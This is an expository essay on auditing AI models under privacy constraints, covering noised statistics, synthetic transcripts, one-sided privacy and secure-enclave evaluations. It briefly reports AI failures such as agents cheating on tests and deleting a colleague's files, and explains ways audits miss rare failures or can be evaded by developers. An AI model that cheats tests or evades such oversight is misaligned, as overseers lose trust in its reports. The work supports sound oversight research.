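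Some transcripts mention people who took no part in the red-teaming. A red-teamer may ask for a neighbour's address, or many red-teamers may ask for damaging stories about the same politician. Hiding any one transcript, or any one red-teamer, does not hide a politician named in 300 transcripts. To protect that politician, the data holder would have to treat each person mentioned as a privacy unit, which requires finding every mention first.

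The simpler approach is to delete names and other identifiers. Ganguli and colleagues searched for patterns such as phone numbers and postal addresses, and removed the matches before publication. They expected the filter to make mistakes. The model had also invented some of the personal details, including an address that does not exist. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports more generally that removing identifiers from text gives little protection, since the rest of the text can still identify a person. This risk matters most for users who describe their own lives, and much less for red-teamers who are playing a part.

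### Secrets about the model

Differential privacy hides what depends on one record. If 200 red-teamers independently find the same weakness in a model, removing any one of their transcripts still leaves ample evidence of it, and a noised table will show its frequency almost exactly. The noise therefore won't hide that weakness, even if the developer considers it too dangerous to publish. If only one red-teamer finds a weakness, the noise will hide it, although an auditor may need that finding more than the 200 matching ones.

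The same applies to hazardous knowledge. Whether a model can give working instructions for a poison and how its developer blocks such requests are both facts about the model.

Anthropic's 2022 release shows how small a part personal privacy can play in a company's decision. Ganguli and colleagues published the attacks together with their reasons for and against doing so. In favour, they argued that open sharing helps others learn about safety failures sooner, and that few groups could afford to collect such data. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and with engineering and computing the total was at least ten times that. They listed five reasons against:

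- Someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model.
- Critics could pick out the worst examples and cause bad publicity.
- Readers could find the material distressing.
- The filter for personal information might have missed some.
- The data might expose unknown weaknesses in systems already in use.

Only the fourth reason concerns personal information, which is what differential privacy was designed to protect. The researchers wrote that most organisations have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because such data is offensive and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about a company's system. They consulted academics and representatives of three other companies but felt they had still decided largely on their own. They called for a neutral forum to settle such questions.

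The release was also incomplete for reasons unrelated to privacy methods. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff had found successful kinds of attack that the paid workers never tried, so an auditor could not have learned of them even from the full dataset without noise.

### Replacing a text with a nearby one

Metric privacy is an attempt to release individual texts in altered form. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces how researchers adapted geo-indistinguishability, which uses planar Laplace noise to protect locations, by replacing the distance between two places with a distance between two texts. As with locations, the guarantee weakens as the distance grows. The distance may be the straight-line distance between the texts' embeddings, the angle between them, or the effort of turning one document's words into the other's.

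A basic version for single words works like this:

1. The program looks up the word's embedding.
2. It adds random noise that becomes exponentially less likely with distance.
3. It finds the word whose embedding lies closest to the noised point and releases that word.

Other methods have a language model paraphrase whole sentences and rely on the randomness in its choice of words, as *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (2025) explains. The result depends on how closely the text resembles the model's training data. An agent's log, which mixes commands, file names and error messages, may not resemble that data closely.

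Xie and colleagues argue that metric privacy preserves more of the useful structure in complex data than local differential privacy does, because it does not have to make every pair of texts hard to tell apart. But the noise grows with the number of dimensions, and embeddings have many more than a map. The average displacement in d dimensions is d/ε, which is 2/ε on a map and 768/ε for an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size.

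Bao and colleagues used embeddings of this size and counted two texts as neighbours if their embeddings were within 0.5 of each other. Texts from unrelated datasets were about 1.3 to 1.5 apart. Keeping the average displacement at 0.5 would require an ε of about 1,500 per unit of distance. The probabilities of a given output for two neighbouring texts could then differ by a factor of up to e^768, which is effectively no guarantee. This worst case overstates the real risk, because most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect which text is nearest. Even so, the noise cannot both provide a meaningful guarantee and leave the text recognisable.

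With word-level noise, the privacy loss also adds up over a transcript, as it does over a location trace. An agent's log of 5,000 words uses the per-word budget 5,000 times.

### Why a similar text may not fail

Whether a model failed can depend on one word, so a small error may make a transcript entirely wrong. "The user had not approved the deletion" and "the user had just approved the deletion" are close in meaning by most measures, but only the first describes a failure. Similarly, a dose of 500 milligrams may be lethal where 50 is harmless. Small errors matter less in location data, where a report that is 200 metres off is still roughly right.

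The usual measures of loss barely register such changes. In *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), the loss from replacing one word with another is

1 − (similarity + 1)/2,

where similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures the angle between the two words' embeddings. A replacement with a similarity of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.1. Embeddings of this kind come from the company that words keep, so opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" tend to lie close together. Swapping them in a medical answer would count as a small loss.

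Altered prompts also make failures harder to reproduce, because a model can refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. If the auditor runs a noised prompt and the model behaves well, the safeguard may work, or the noise may have changed the phrase that triggered the failure. The method is supposed to give users plausible deniability, but it also lets the developer blame the noise for a harmful answer in the transcript.

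Most published tests of altered text do not measure whether a transcript still shows the model's failure. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) evaluates word-level noise by how well a classifier can still detect the writer's sentiment or ailment, how close the meaning stays to the original, and how fluently the text reads. A transcript could score well on all three measures even if the noise had removed the failure.

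Even by these measures, the losses are noticeable. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) tested methods that use AI models to remove identifying content, without differential privacy. The methods were meant to remove every sign of one film franchise from 49 Reddit comments. One method left the comments with a similarity of 0.77 to the originals and still did not hide the franchise completely. A film franchise is easier to hide than the identity of someone who has described an illness over twenty messages.

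### Synthetic transcripts

Instead of altering real texts, a holder can publish artificial ones that resemble the collection as a whole. One approach trains a language model on the private texts, adds noise during training, and has the model write new ones. Another is Private Evolution, the voting method that Apple's polling of emails resembles. Bao and colleagues use a third approach:

1. Each user's device computes the embedding of a text, compresses it to 20 numbers, and works out which cell of a 20-dimensional grid it falls in.
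2. The device takes part with a set probability, which is 30 per cent at ε = 4. The servers keep only cells with at least 30 participants.
3. The servers obtain the average embedding of each remaining cell, with noise, but not any single embedding.
4. A model turns each average back into a text.

Every published text represents at least 30 real ones. At ε = 8, the method kept 424 cells from about 1.5 million chatbot queries and 89 from 2.3 million instructions to AI models. This design is useful for learning what people commonly ask.

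Bao and colleagues measured recall, the share of real texts that had a synthetic text within a distance of 0.75. They called a text infrequent if it had fewer than 100 neighbours, and measured recall with and without infrequent texts.

| Dataset | Infrequent texts | Recall on frequent texts, ε = 4 | Recall on all texts, ε = 4 | Recall on all texts, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 20% | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
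| User queries (TaylorAI) | 66% | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Chatbot queries (LMSYS) | 70% | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Instructions to AI models | 90% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The last two columns are close together, so the noise causes only a small part of the loss on all texts, and most of it comes from the minimum cell size. Restaurant reviews resemble each other, so they survive that minimum well. Chatbot prompts are much more varied, and about 70 per cent of them count as infrequent.

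Bao and colleagues report that with their settings, the minimum count for a frequent text cannot go below about 100, because a lower minimum would make the chance of exposing somebody too large. The privacy unit in these experiments is also a single query. The LMSYS collection holds a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses, so protecting everything one person wrote would require more noise.

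Common texts lose detail as well. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic Yelp reviews and had them predict the star ratings of real ones. A classifier trained on real reviews was right 63 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 20 per cent. At ε = 4, classifiers trained on texts from the researchers' own method were right 30 to 32 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a Private Evolution method that relies on a trusted holder. At ε = 8 the gap narrowed, with 42 to 45 per cent for the researchers' method and 51 per cent for the other.

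Other research suggests that losing unusual records is hard to avoid, because they are the hardest to protect. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises evidence that attacks on synthetic data succeed more often against rare individuals, even under differential privacy. It proposes estimating how unusual each record is and giving the most unusual ones less influence on the result. It rejects leaving them out altogether, because that would make the data less useful for minority groups. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tests for leaks separately among texts with rare labels, because an average over all texts could hide a leak that affects only a few.

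Reducing the influence of unusual records also reduces the influence of the failures a safety auditor is looking for. A log in which an agent deletes a colleague's files is unusual among a million ordinary ones, but an algorithm that measures only rarity can't distinguish it from the log of an eccentric user.

A more basic problem with a synthetic transcript as evidence is that it describes an event that never happened, so the auditor has nothing to confirm. If the transcript shows a model helping with a fraud, the model may have done so many times, or the program that wrote the text may have combined a question about fraud with a helpful answer about tax. Synthetic records caused a similar problem in the simulated fairness audits, where they obscured the racial disparities the auditors were looking for.

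Synthetic texts are more useful as test questions. An auditor can give the model synthetic prompts that resemble what people really ask and keep the answers. Those answers are the model's real behaviour, and the auditor can read, rate and repeat them without anyone's permission.

### A benchmark built from noised accounts

*FinancialAuditBench* applies this idea to company accounts. Huang and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on realistic accounts, but real ones are confidential and invented figures were hard to judge. Even experienced accountants could not always tell whether a number was plausible, such as the share of raw material that a medium-sized manufacturer wastes, without checking a client's confidential files.

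The team therefore took statistics from past audits, with the clients' data used under authorisation, and built artificial companies around them:

1. Accountants and a language model chose the variables that matter, such as financial ratios and types of accounting adjustment.
2. A language model extracted these values from the files of real audits. The team limited how much each audit could contribute and added noise to the combined statistics.
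3. The team built a network of about 250 variables with around 1,000 links. The program draws some values at random from the noised statistics and calculates others by accounting rules. For example, it draws a company's revenue and the share spent on wages, then multiplies them to get the payroll.
4. Accountants reviewed the resulting documents for implausible or inconsistent details, and the team corrected the network.

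The result is six artificial companies, with an average of 179 files each, and 90 tasks. In half of the tasks an agent completes a spreadsheet, and in the other half it reviews one and corrects the errors. The noised statistics reduced the human work but did not come close to replacing it, since accountants still spent more than 1,100 hours on the project.

The privacy unit is one audit file, which covers one company for one period. The total budget for 36 calculations is ε = 3.65 with δ = 0.00001. The team fixed an upper limit before opening any of the real files, so it could not loosen the guarantee after seeing disappointing results. If the real files include five yearly audits of the same client, simple addition gives that client a weaker guarantee of about ε = 18.

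The differential privacy guarantee covers only the statistics. Accountants who had worked on real audits also shaped the artificial companies. The team told them not to refer to any particular client, but no mathematical limit applies to what they might reveal from memory. The accounting firms' working methods needed separate protection, so the team wrote new spreadsheet templates instead of copying any firm's own.

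Rare features of real companies are unlikely to have survived. If the team had divided the budget evenly among the 36 calculations, the noise on a simple count of audits would have had a standard deviation of about eight, so a bookkeeping trick found in three clients would not have stood out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their companies may be less complex than real ones, and they want later versions to include incomplete, inconsistent and badly organised records. An agent's worst mistakes may well occur in such records.

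The noise was added before the tests began, and the logs record the agents' behaviour exactly. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 96 per cent of the individual items right, but it satisfied all the scored items together 69 per cent of the time. Anyone can open the logs to see which items it missed and how.

AI developers could similarly publish noised statistics about how customers use their agents, such as the length of tasks, the tools involved and the number of files. An outside evaluator could build artificial workplaces to match these statistics and publish every log. This would work for failures that occur under common conditions, but it would miss any failure that depends on one customer's unusual set-up, because the noise would have hidden that set-up from the evaluator.

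### What developers and evaluators hand over

Evaluators differ widely in how much they publish. Anthropic's 2022 release and *FinancialAuditBench* contain complete transcripts. Gray Swan publishes cheating rates but keeps its questions private, and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly reports averages. Leaderboards, research papers and company blogs present scores in incompatible formats and often leave out the details readers need to interpret them.

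The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers to include some raw evaluation material in the report they send to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, before they put a model on the market. For each relevant evaluation, they must provide "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs", which can include an agent's complete run. They must also provide any particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a serious risk, and a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the AI Office asks.

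The same measure calls for all relevant results and an explanation of how the developer ran and scored each test. The stated purpose of the samples is to let others interpret the results independently. The measure does not mention adding noise.

Five random samples are enough to see what a test looks like and to notice a badly broken grader. They are very unlikely to contain a rare failure:

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that five random samples include a failure |
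|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 8% (Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate) | 34% |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate) | 4% |
| 0.01% (the example of a million runs) | 0.05% |

For rare failures, the requirement to hand over runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk therefore matters much more than the five samples. It is also easier to evade, because the developer decides which runs qualify. Even an honest developer would have nothing to send if it never read its logs. The AI Office can request more random samples, but it would need about 30,000 for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

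The code is voluntary. Developers may show they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but the Commission can demand information from them either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and suggests it may influence practice elsewhere. The samples go to a regulator, not the public, so academics and other outside auditors have no right to them under this measure.

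## Privacy definitions that permit a search for rare records

An algorithm that satisfies differential privacy with a small ε cannot reliably tell an auditor whether a particular failure is in the logs, because its output must reveal little about whether any one record is present. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls fraud detection and differential privacy "intrinsically conflicting". Several research groups have therefore changed the definition so that some records lose part or all of their protection.

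### Why a private test misses a lone record

Suppose a test examines a set of logs and answers yes if a particular failing log is among them. Let d be the chance of a yes when the log is present (the detection rate) and f the chance of a yes when it is absent (the false-alarm rate). The sets with and without the log are neighbours, so the definition applies to both answers:

d ≤ e^ε × f, and 1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − d).

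At ε = 1, the first inequality limits the detection rate to 2.7 times the false-alarm rate. A test that raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time can detect the failure at most 2.7 per cent of the time. The second inequality is stricter for sensitive tests. A test that detects the failure 95 per cent of the time must also raise a false alarm at least 86 per cent of the time when there is no failure.

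Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, combine the two limits into one. Either the rate of missed failures or the rate of false alarms must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). If both were lower, d would be greater than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and therefore greater than e^ε × f, which would violate the first inequality. This minimum is 27 per cent at ε = 1 and 47.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, where the test is barely better than a coin toss. Reducing both error rates to 1 per cent requires an ε of about 4.6.

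The limit weakens quickly when several logs show the same failure, because the formula multiplies ε by the number of logs. With five such logs and ε = 1, the minimum error falls to 0.7 per cent, so a noised count can reveal a group of failures.

### Protecting some people and not others

In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) consider an agency that holds records of who contacts whom and wants to find terrorists or people with an infectious disease. They divide the population into a targeted group, whom the agency may identify, and a protected group. Two networks count as neighbours only if they have the same targeted and protected people and differ in the contacts of one protected person. The usual ε limit applies to these neighbours, so it restricts what the published list of targets can reveal about a protected person's contacts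 but does not hide who is a target.

Even a list that names only real targets can expose someone else. In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, you have a rare, stigmatised disease and have discussed it with your uncle, who is a specialist, and with your small-town doctor. If both are arrested for fraud related to that disease, your neighbours may guess that you are the link between them.

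The search works as follows:

1. Starting from a known target, the agency investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of every new target it confirms, until there are none left to check. This step needs no noise, because the group it finds depends only on links between targets.
2. To find a separate group, the agency scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts, and adds Laplace noise to each score.
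3. It investigates people in order of their noised scores until it confirms another target, then returns to step 1.

The privacy loss is ε for each additional group, however many people the agency investigates.

Kearns and colleagues tested this on 235,710 film actors linked by shared films and 956,043 scientists linked by shared papers, with simulated targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise. It fell further behind when the groups were of more even size, and both searches did badly when the targets were scattered in small groups. The reported factor e^ε was about 1.17 in the first case and stayed below 2 in all three. (The proof in the supplement covers a variant with a stopping rule, which needs four times as much noise for the same ε. By that accounting, the 1.17 would be about 1.9.)

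An AI company could use such a search to trace a network of abusive accounts through the prompts or payment details they share. The search would be little help in finding an isolated model failure, which has no links to other records.

A simpler method also satisfies the definition. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could investigate everyone and publish only the confirmed targets. This achieves ε = 0 because the result doesn't depend on anyone's contacts. They reject it as too expensive and hard to defend socially, but a grading program can read a million test logs cheaply. A developer could have people check the logs that the program flags, then give the auditor every confirmed failure in full. The guarantee covers what the published list reveals, but not what the investigators read along the way. Kearns and colleagues classify that reading as a separate privacy loss, which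 they call "intrusion".

The case for removing protection is also much stronger for misuse than for model failure. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud has arguably given up some claim to privacy, but the auditor wants the conversation in which a person in distress, who did nothing wrong, received a dangerous answer. A published transcript may also expose other people it mentions, whereas the search publishes only the targets' names.

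### Protection that weakens as a record becomes more unusual

Kearns and colleagues assume that each person is either a target or not, regardless of the other records in the data. They leave open the case where that status depends on the other records, as it does for a log that stands out only because no other log resembles it. Asif and colleagues address this case with a definition they call sensitive privacy.

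A record is an anomaly here if at most β records, including itself, lie within a distance r of it. A record is k-sensitive if adding or removing up to k records could make it normal, that is, if at least β + 1 − k records already lie within that distance. The usual ε limit applies to any two datasets that differ in one k-sensitive record, so normal and nearly normal records get full protection. For a more unusual record, the limit is ε times the number of one-record changes, each to a k-sensitive record, needed to get from one dataset to the other.

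The algorithm answers one question, whether a given record is in the dataset as an anomaly. It works out the true answer and then gives the opposite one with probability

e^(−ε(λ − 1)) / (1 + e^ε),

where λ is a lower bound on how many permitted changes it would take to alter the true answer. When λ = 1, this is the minimum error under ordinary differential privacy.

Suppose β = 50, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, and an auditor asks about a log that has only four others near it. Then λ is 42, and the algorithm answers wrongly 0.8 per cent of the time. The best test under ordinary differential privacy with the same ε would be wrong 47.5 per cent of the time. The greater accuracy means weaker privacy for that log, since the answer reveals its presence about as clearly as an ordinary release with ε = 4.8 could.

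Asif and colleagues compared the two methods on real data at ε = 0.1. Precision is the share of flagged records that were anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the method flagged.

| Dataset | Records | Anomalies | Precision, ordinary | Precision, sensitive | Recall, ordinary | Recall, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck failures | 60,000 | 677 | 99% | 99% | 53% | 99.5% |
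| Mammography | 11,183 | 75 | 2% | 20% | 53% | 99.8% |
| Thyroid disease | 3,772 | 61 | 14% | 31% | 53% | 90% |

Under sensitive privacy, the search found nearly all the anomalies in the two larger datasets, but four out of five of the mammography records it flagged were normal. Most of these false flags probably occurred because normal records close to the boundary keep their full protection. Larger datasets allow a larger β, which leaves more room between the boundary and a real outlier.

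An auditor would still have to know which log to ask about, because the algorithm checks a named record. The researchers left listing every anomaly to future work. Questions about logs more than 2r apart can share one privacy budget, so an auditor could check many unrelated kinds of failure within that budget. The privacy loss from repeated questions about similar logs adds up as usual.

The definition also removes protection from unusual records, which may be harmless. Bao and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the chatbot queries in one public collection had fewer than 100 neighbours. With a similar cutoff for anomalies, most users would have weaker protection, including people who merely write about uncommon subjects. If only identical texts counted as similar, almost every long conversation would be an anomaly.

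Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021), in *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy*, show that the protection sensitive privacy gives depends heavily on which records count as normal. If no record counts as normal, an algorithm that publishes exact answers satisfies the definition. If every record is sensitive, the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy. They also show that anomalies can lose all protection when only identical records count as similar and k is less than β.

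A later proposal, *DPOAD* (2022), lets outside analysts help set the level of protection. The data owners first release several noised versions of their data, which are too noisy for finding anomalies. The analysts send back information about how the anomaly scores are distributed, and the owners use it to reduce the noise that protects the anomalies. An auditor could take part in this exchange, but would then influence which users lose protection.

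### Releasing real records at random

The first two definitions let an auditor learn that a record exists. Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, provide a way to hand over the record itself, unaltered. A policy marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive, for instance according to whether the person has consented to sharing. For every dataset D, and every D′ made by replacing one sensitive record in D with any other record, a mechanism M must satisfy

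Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The rule is one-sided because it does not apply when the record being replaced is non-sensitive.

Publishing all the non-sensitive records and withholding the rest reveals that any missing record is sensitive. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack. For example, if a building's tracking system hides people only while they are in the smokers' lounge, anyone who can't find Bob in the system knows he is in the lounge.

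One algorithm for one-sided differential privacy withholds every sensitive record and publishes each non-sensitive one with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63 per cent at ε = 1 and 9.5 per cent at ε = 0.1. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that a missing record may therefore be a non-sensitive one left out by chance. If 1 per cent of records are sensitive and ε = 1, a missing record has a 2.7 per cent chance of being sensitive.

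The researchers tested this on Wi-Fi traces from 64 access points in a university building, which gave about 585,000 daily trajectories from 16,000 users. They counted a trajectory as sensitive if it passed through any of a chosen set of places. They then trained a program on the published trajectories to distinguish people who worked in the building from visitors. Its error was close to 10 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. Training on all the non-sensitive records gave about the same error. An ordinary differentially private classifier did little better than guessing.

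The advantage was smaller for counts. When the researchers counted how many people connected to each access point in each hour at ε = 1, one-sided methods were more accurate only if more than about a quarter of the trajectories were non-sensitive. Counting from the published sample can be less accurate than adding Laplace noise, because the number of missing records grows with the dataset while the noise stays the same. For a table of 10,000 cells at ε = 0.1, the sample is less accurate above about 220,000 records.

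The main benefit for an auditor is that a published log is real evidence, which the auditor can read, rate and reproduce. If m non-sensitive logs show a failure, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − e^(−mε). At ε = 1, that chance is 63 per cent for a single log and 99 per cent for five. At ε = 0.1, it is 9.5 per cent for a single log and 39 per cent for five.

This would suit a collection in which some red-teamers have agreed to publication and others have not. It would not reveal a failure that occurred only in a sensitive conversation, because the algorithm never publishes sensitive conversations. The developer could mark all confirmed failures as non-sensitive, but the users in those conversations would then have no privacy guarantee.

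### Wrong labels

All three definitions depend on someone deciding which records lose protection, and a mistake has different consequences under each.

| Definition | Who or what decides | Effect on an innocent user of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Protected and targeted groups | An investigation, assumed to be infallible | The user appears on the published list |
| Sensitive privacy | Whoever chooses the distance, β and k | Protection weakens the more unusual the user's record is |
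| One-sided differential privacy | Whoever writes and applies the policy | At ε = 1, a 63 per cent chance that the record is published in full |

The assumption that an investigation never errs is the hardest to meet with AI logs. Suppose a grading program made errors at the rate assumed in the example of a million test runs. A company that published every conversation the program flagged would expose ten innocent users for each real failure. Human reviewers could remove most of the errors, but they would have to read innocent users' conversations.

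Wrongly marking logs as sensitive favours the developer. A company that writes its own one-sided policy can mark embarrassing logs as sensitive, and the auditor will never see them. Doudalis and colleagues take the policy as given and leave how to write a comprehensive one to later work. An auditor could insist on approving the policy, but could not check how the company applied it without seeing the withheld logs.

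### What a missing record reveals

The protection against exclusion attacks also weakens over repeated releases. If a company publishes a sample every month at ε = 1, a user with one non-sensitive log a month and no sensitive ones has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missing from ten samples in a row. Anyone who knows that a user was active throughout but never appeared can be fairly sure that the user's logs are sensitive.

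Related records cause another leak. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a place that people can reach only by passing through sensitive locations, so publishing a visit to that place reveals the rest of the route. Similarly, a published log might show an agent opening a file that it created in a withheld session. The guarantee assumes that an attacker knows of no such connections.

Asif and colleagues object that a one-sided mechanism can reveal whether a sensitive record is present. Their example does not prove this because it breaks the one-sided rule, but a weaker form of the objection holds. An output can prove that a sensitive record is absent, and the chance of such an output is up to 63 per cent at ε = 1. This happens whenever the algorithm publishes Bob's location, which shows that he was not in the lounge.

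The random sampling also lets a dishonest developer blame chance for any missing log. The auditor can't check this by inspecting the random draws, because any log that was drawn for publication but did not appear would have to be sensitive, and the sampling is meant to hide which logs are sensitive. Someone both sides trust would have to check the draws against the full set of logs.

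## Letting auditors see the records under restriction

A secure enclave can replace the trusted person for some checks. Other checks require an auditor to read the records, under a contract, law or court order that restricts what the auditor may do with them. Both approaches leave the records intact, so a rare failure stays in the data. They restrict who may see the records, which programs may run on them and what information may leave.

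### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

If an auditor sends secret test questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but few developers will. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run the test on hardware that neither side can look inside.

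The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents. A test then proceeds as follows:

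1. As the software loads, each layer measures the next by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The chip signs the fingerprints in an attestation report. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect, which they can build themselves from public source code.
3. Each party uploads its program, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved all the code.
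4. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
5. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the results to whichever party the two agreed on, and shuts down.

Step 3 is awkward when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its program, as long as a checking tool confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows that the hidden lines perform only harmless operations, such as adding and multiplying, without learning how the developer arranged those operations.

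The protection fails if a chip's secret numbers leak, or if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. The parties also have to trust the manufacturer's lowest-level software, which is closed to inspection.

### From five biology questions to a Gemini model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the PySyft software for such tests, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

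Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that a researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data, which had the right format but invented contents. The code came with policies on its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Because both the model and the questions were public, the trial tested the procedure but not whether either side would trust it with real secrets.

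Google let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private, in a pilot it announced on 27 August 2026 (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

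AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs themselves, so they could reread and re-rate the text of each response and did not depend on a grading program from Google. The general design in *Double Blind Evals* sends only aggregate results to the evaluator, which would have been much less useful for checking a rare failure. The test needed no privacy noise because the prompts came from the evaluators, not from users. The paper reports no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence that such a test is possible but not evidence that Gemini is safe.

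Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, because Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary code, which would have taken too much engineering to rewrite with open-source parts. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

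Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and the service that vouched for the software. The design protects an auditor from a cloud company that has no stake in the result, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. A developer determined to steal the questions would have had more room to do so than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. The pilot gives better protection against accidents, such as test questions ending up in a store of training data. Accidents may be the more common problem, since Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

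The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model. Speed is a smaller obstacle, because the encryption slows the chips by less than 5 per cent. In both OpenMined's trial and Google's pilot, getting people to agree took most of the time, and *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

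Auditors also can't tell from an enclave alone whether the model inside it is the one customers use. Beers and Toner mention that future systems might include checks against swapping in a different model or deleting a model's logs before an audit.

### What may leave the enclave

The same approach works when the developer holds the records and the auditor supplies only a program. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and let outside researchers run approved code on it. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found, without ever seeing the data, that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. They suggest using this setup to measure how often a chatbot gives toxic responses.

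Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes an auditor who receives only the results of an agreed computation. But those results may expose someone. If the agreed program searches a million conversations for dangerous medical advice and returns the ones it finds, the auditor will receive a patient's conversation in full.

Exact counts can be just as revealing. If 12 users in a town asked about a certain illness, and the count drops to 11 when the auditor leaves out everyone over 80, then one person over 80 in that town asked about it. Even yes/no answers can together identify a record, because each one can halve the number of candidates. Twenty exact answers are enough to single out one record among a million.

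The two parties therefore need rules about outputs, and suitable rules depend on what the auditor is taking out.

| What leaves | What the auditor can establish | Whom it may expose | A suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's responses to the auditor's prompts | What the model did in the test | Usually no user | A cap on length, so that the weights can't leave too |
| Counts from users' conversations | How often a listed failure occurs | Users in small groups | A small privacy budget or a minimum size |
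| Users' conversations | Whether a failure happened, and how | The user and anyone mentioned | Review by a person, and a contract |

Differential privacy is useful in the middle row. The auditor's program can read the exact records inside the enclave, and noise is added only to the counts that leave it. In the example of a million test runs with 100 failures, the auditor would receive a total close to 100, and attestation would confirm that the agreed program had done the counting. The auditor would therefore have less need to trust the developer's arithmetic than under ordinary central differential privacy.

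The auditor could then ask to read ten of the 100 cases under a contract. Those ten would have no differential privacy guarantee, but no outsider would read the other 999,990 runs. If only one run had failed, the first step would probably miss it, because an enclave does not change how much a noised answer can reveal about a single record.

An auditor who works only through programs also has to know what to search for. Mock data helps with writing the code, but it contains only what its makers thought to include, so someone has to read real records to find a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

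### Scoring an agent's actions under encryption

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes SealCall, a system for a different kind of check, in which the auditor is a security service that decides whether an AI agent's action looks safe before the agent takes it. Suppose a company tells an agent to send a customer the public version of a price quotation. To notice that the agent is about to send the internal version instead, the service would normally have to see the instructions, the message and the agent's history.

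SealCall avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

1. Software under the user's control turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers, 256 in a typical configuration, and encrypts it.
2. The service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, 16 in that configuration, and returns the similarities, still encrypted.
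3. The user's software decrypts them and blocks the action if the highest similarity reaches a set threshold.
4. If the action has changed in the meantime, the software requires a new check.

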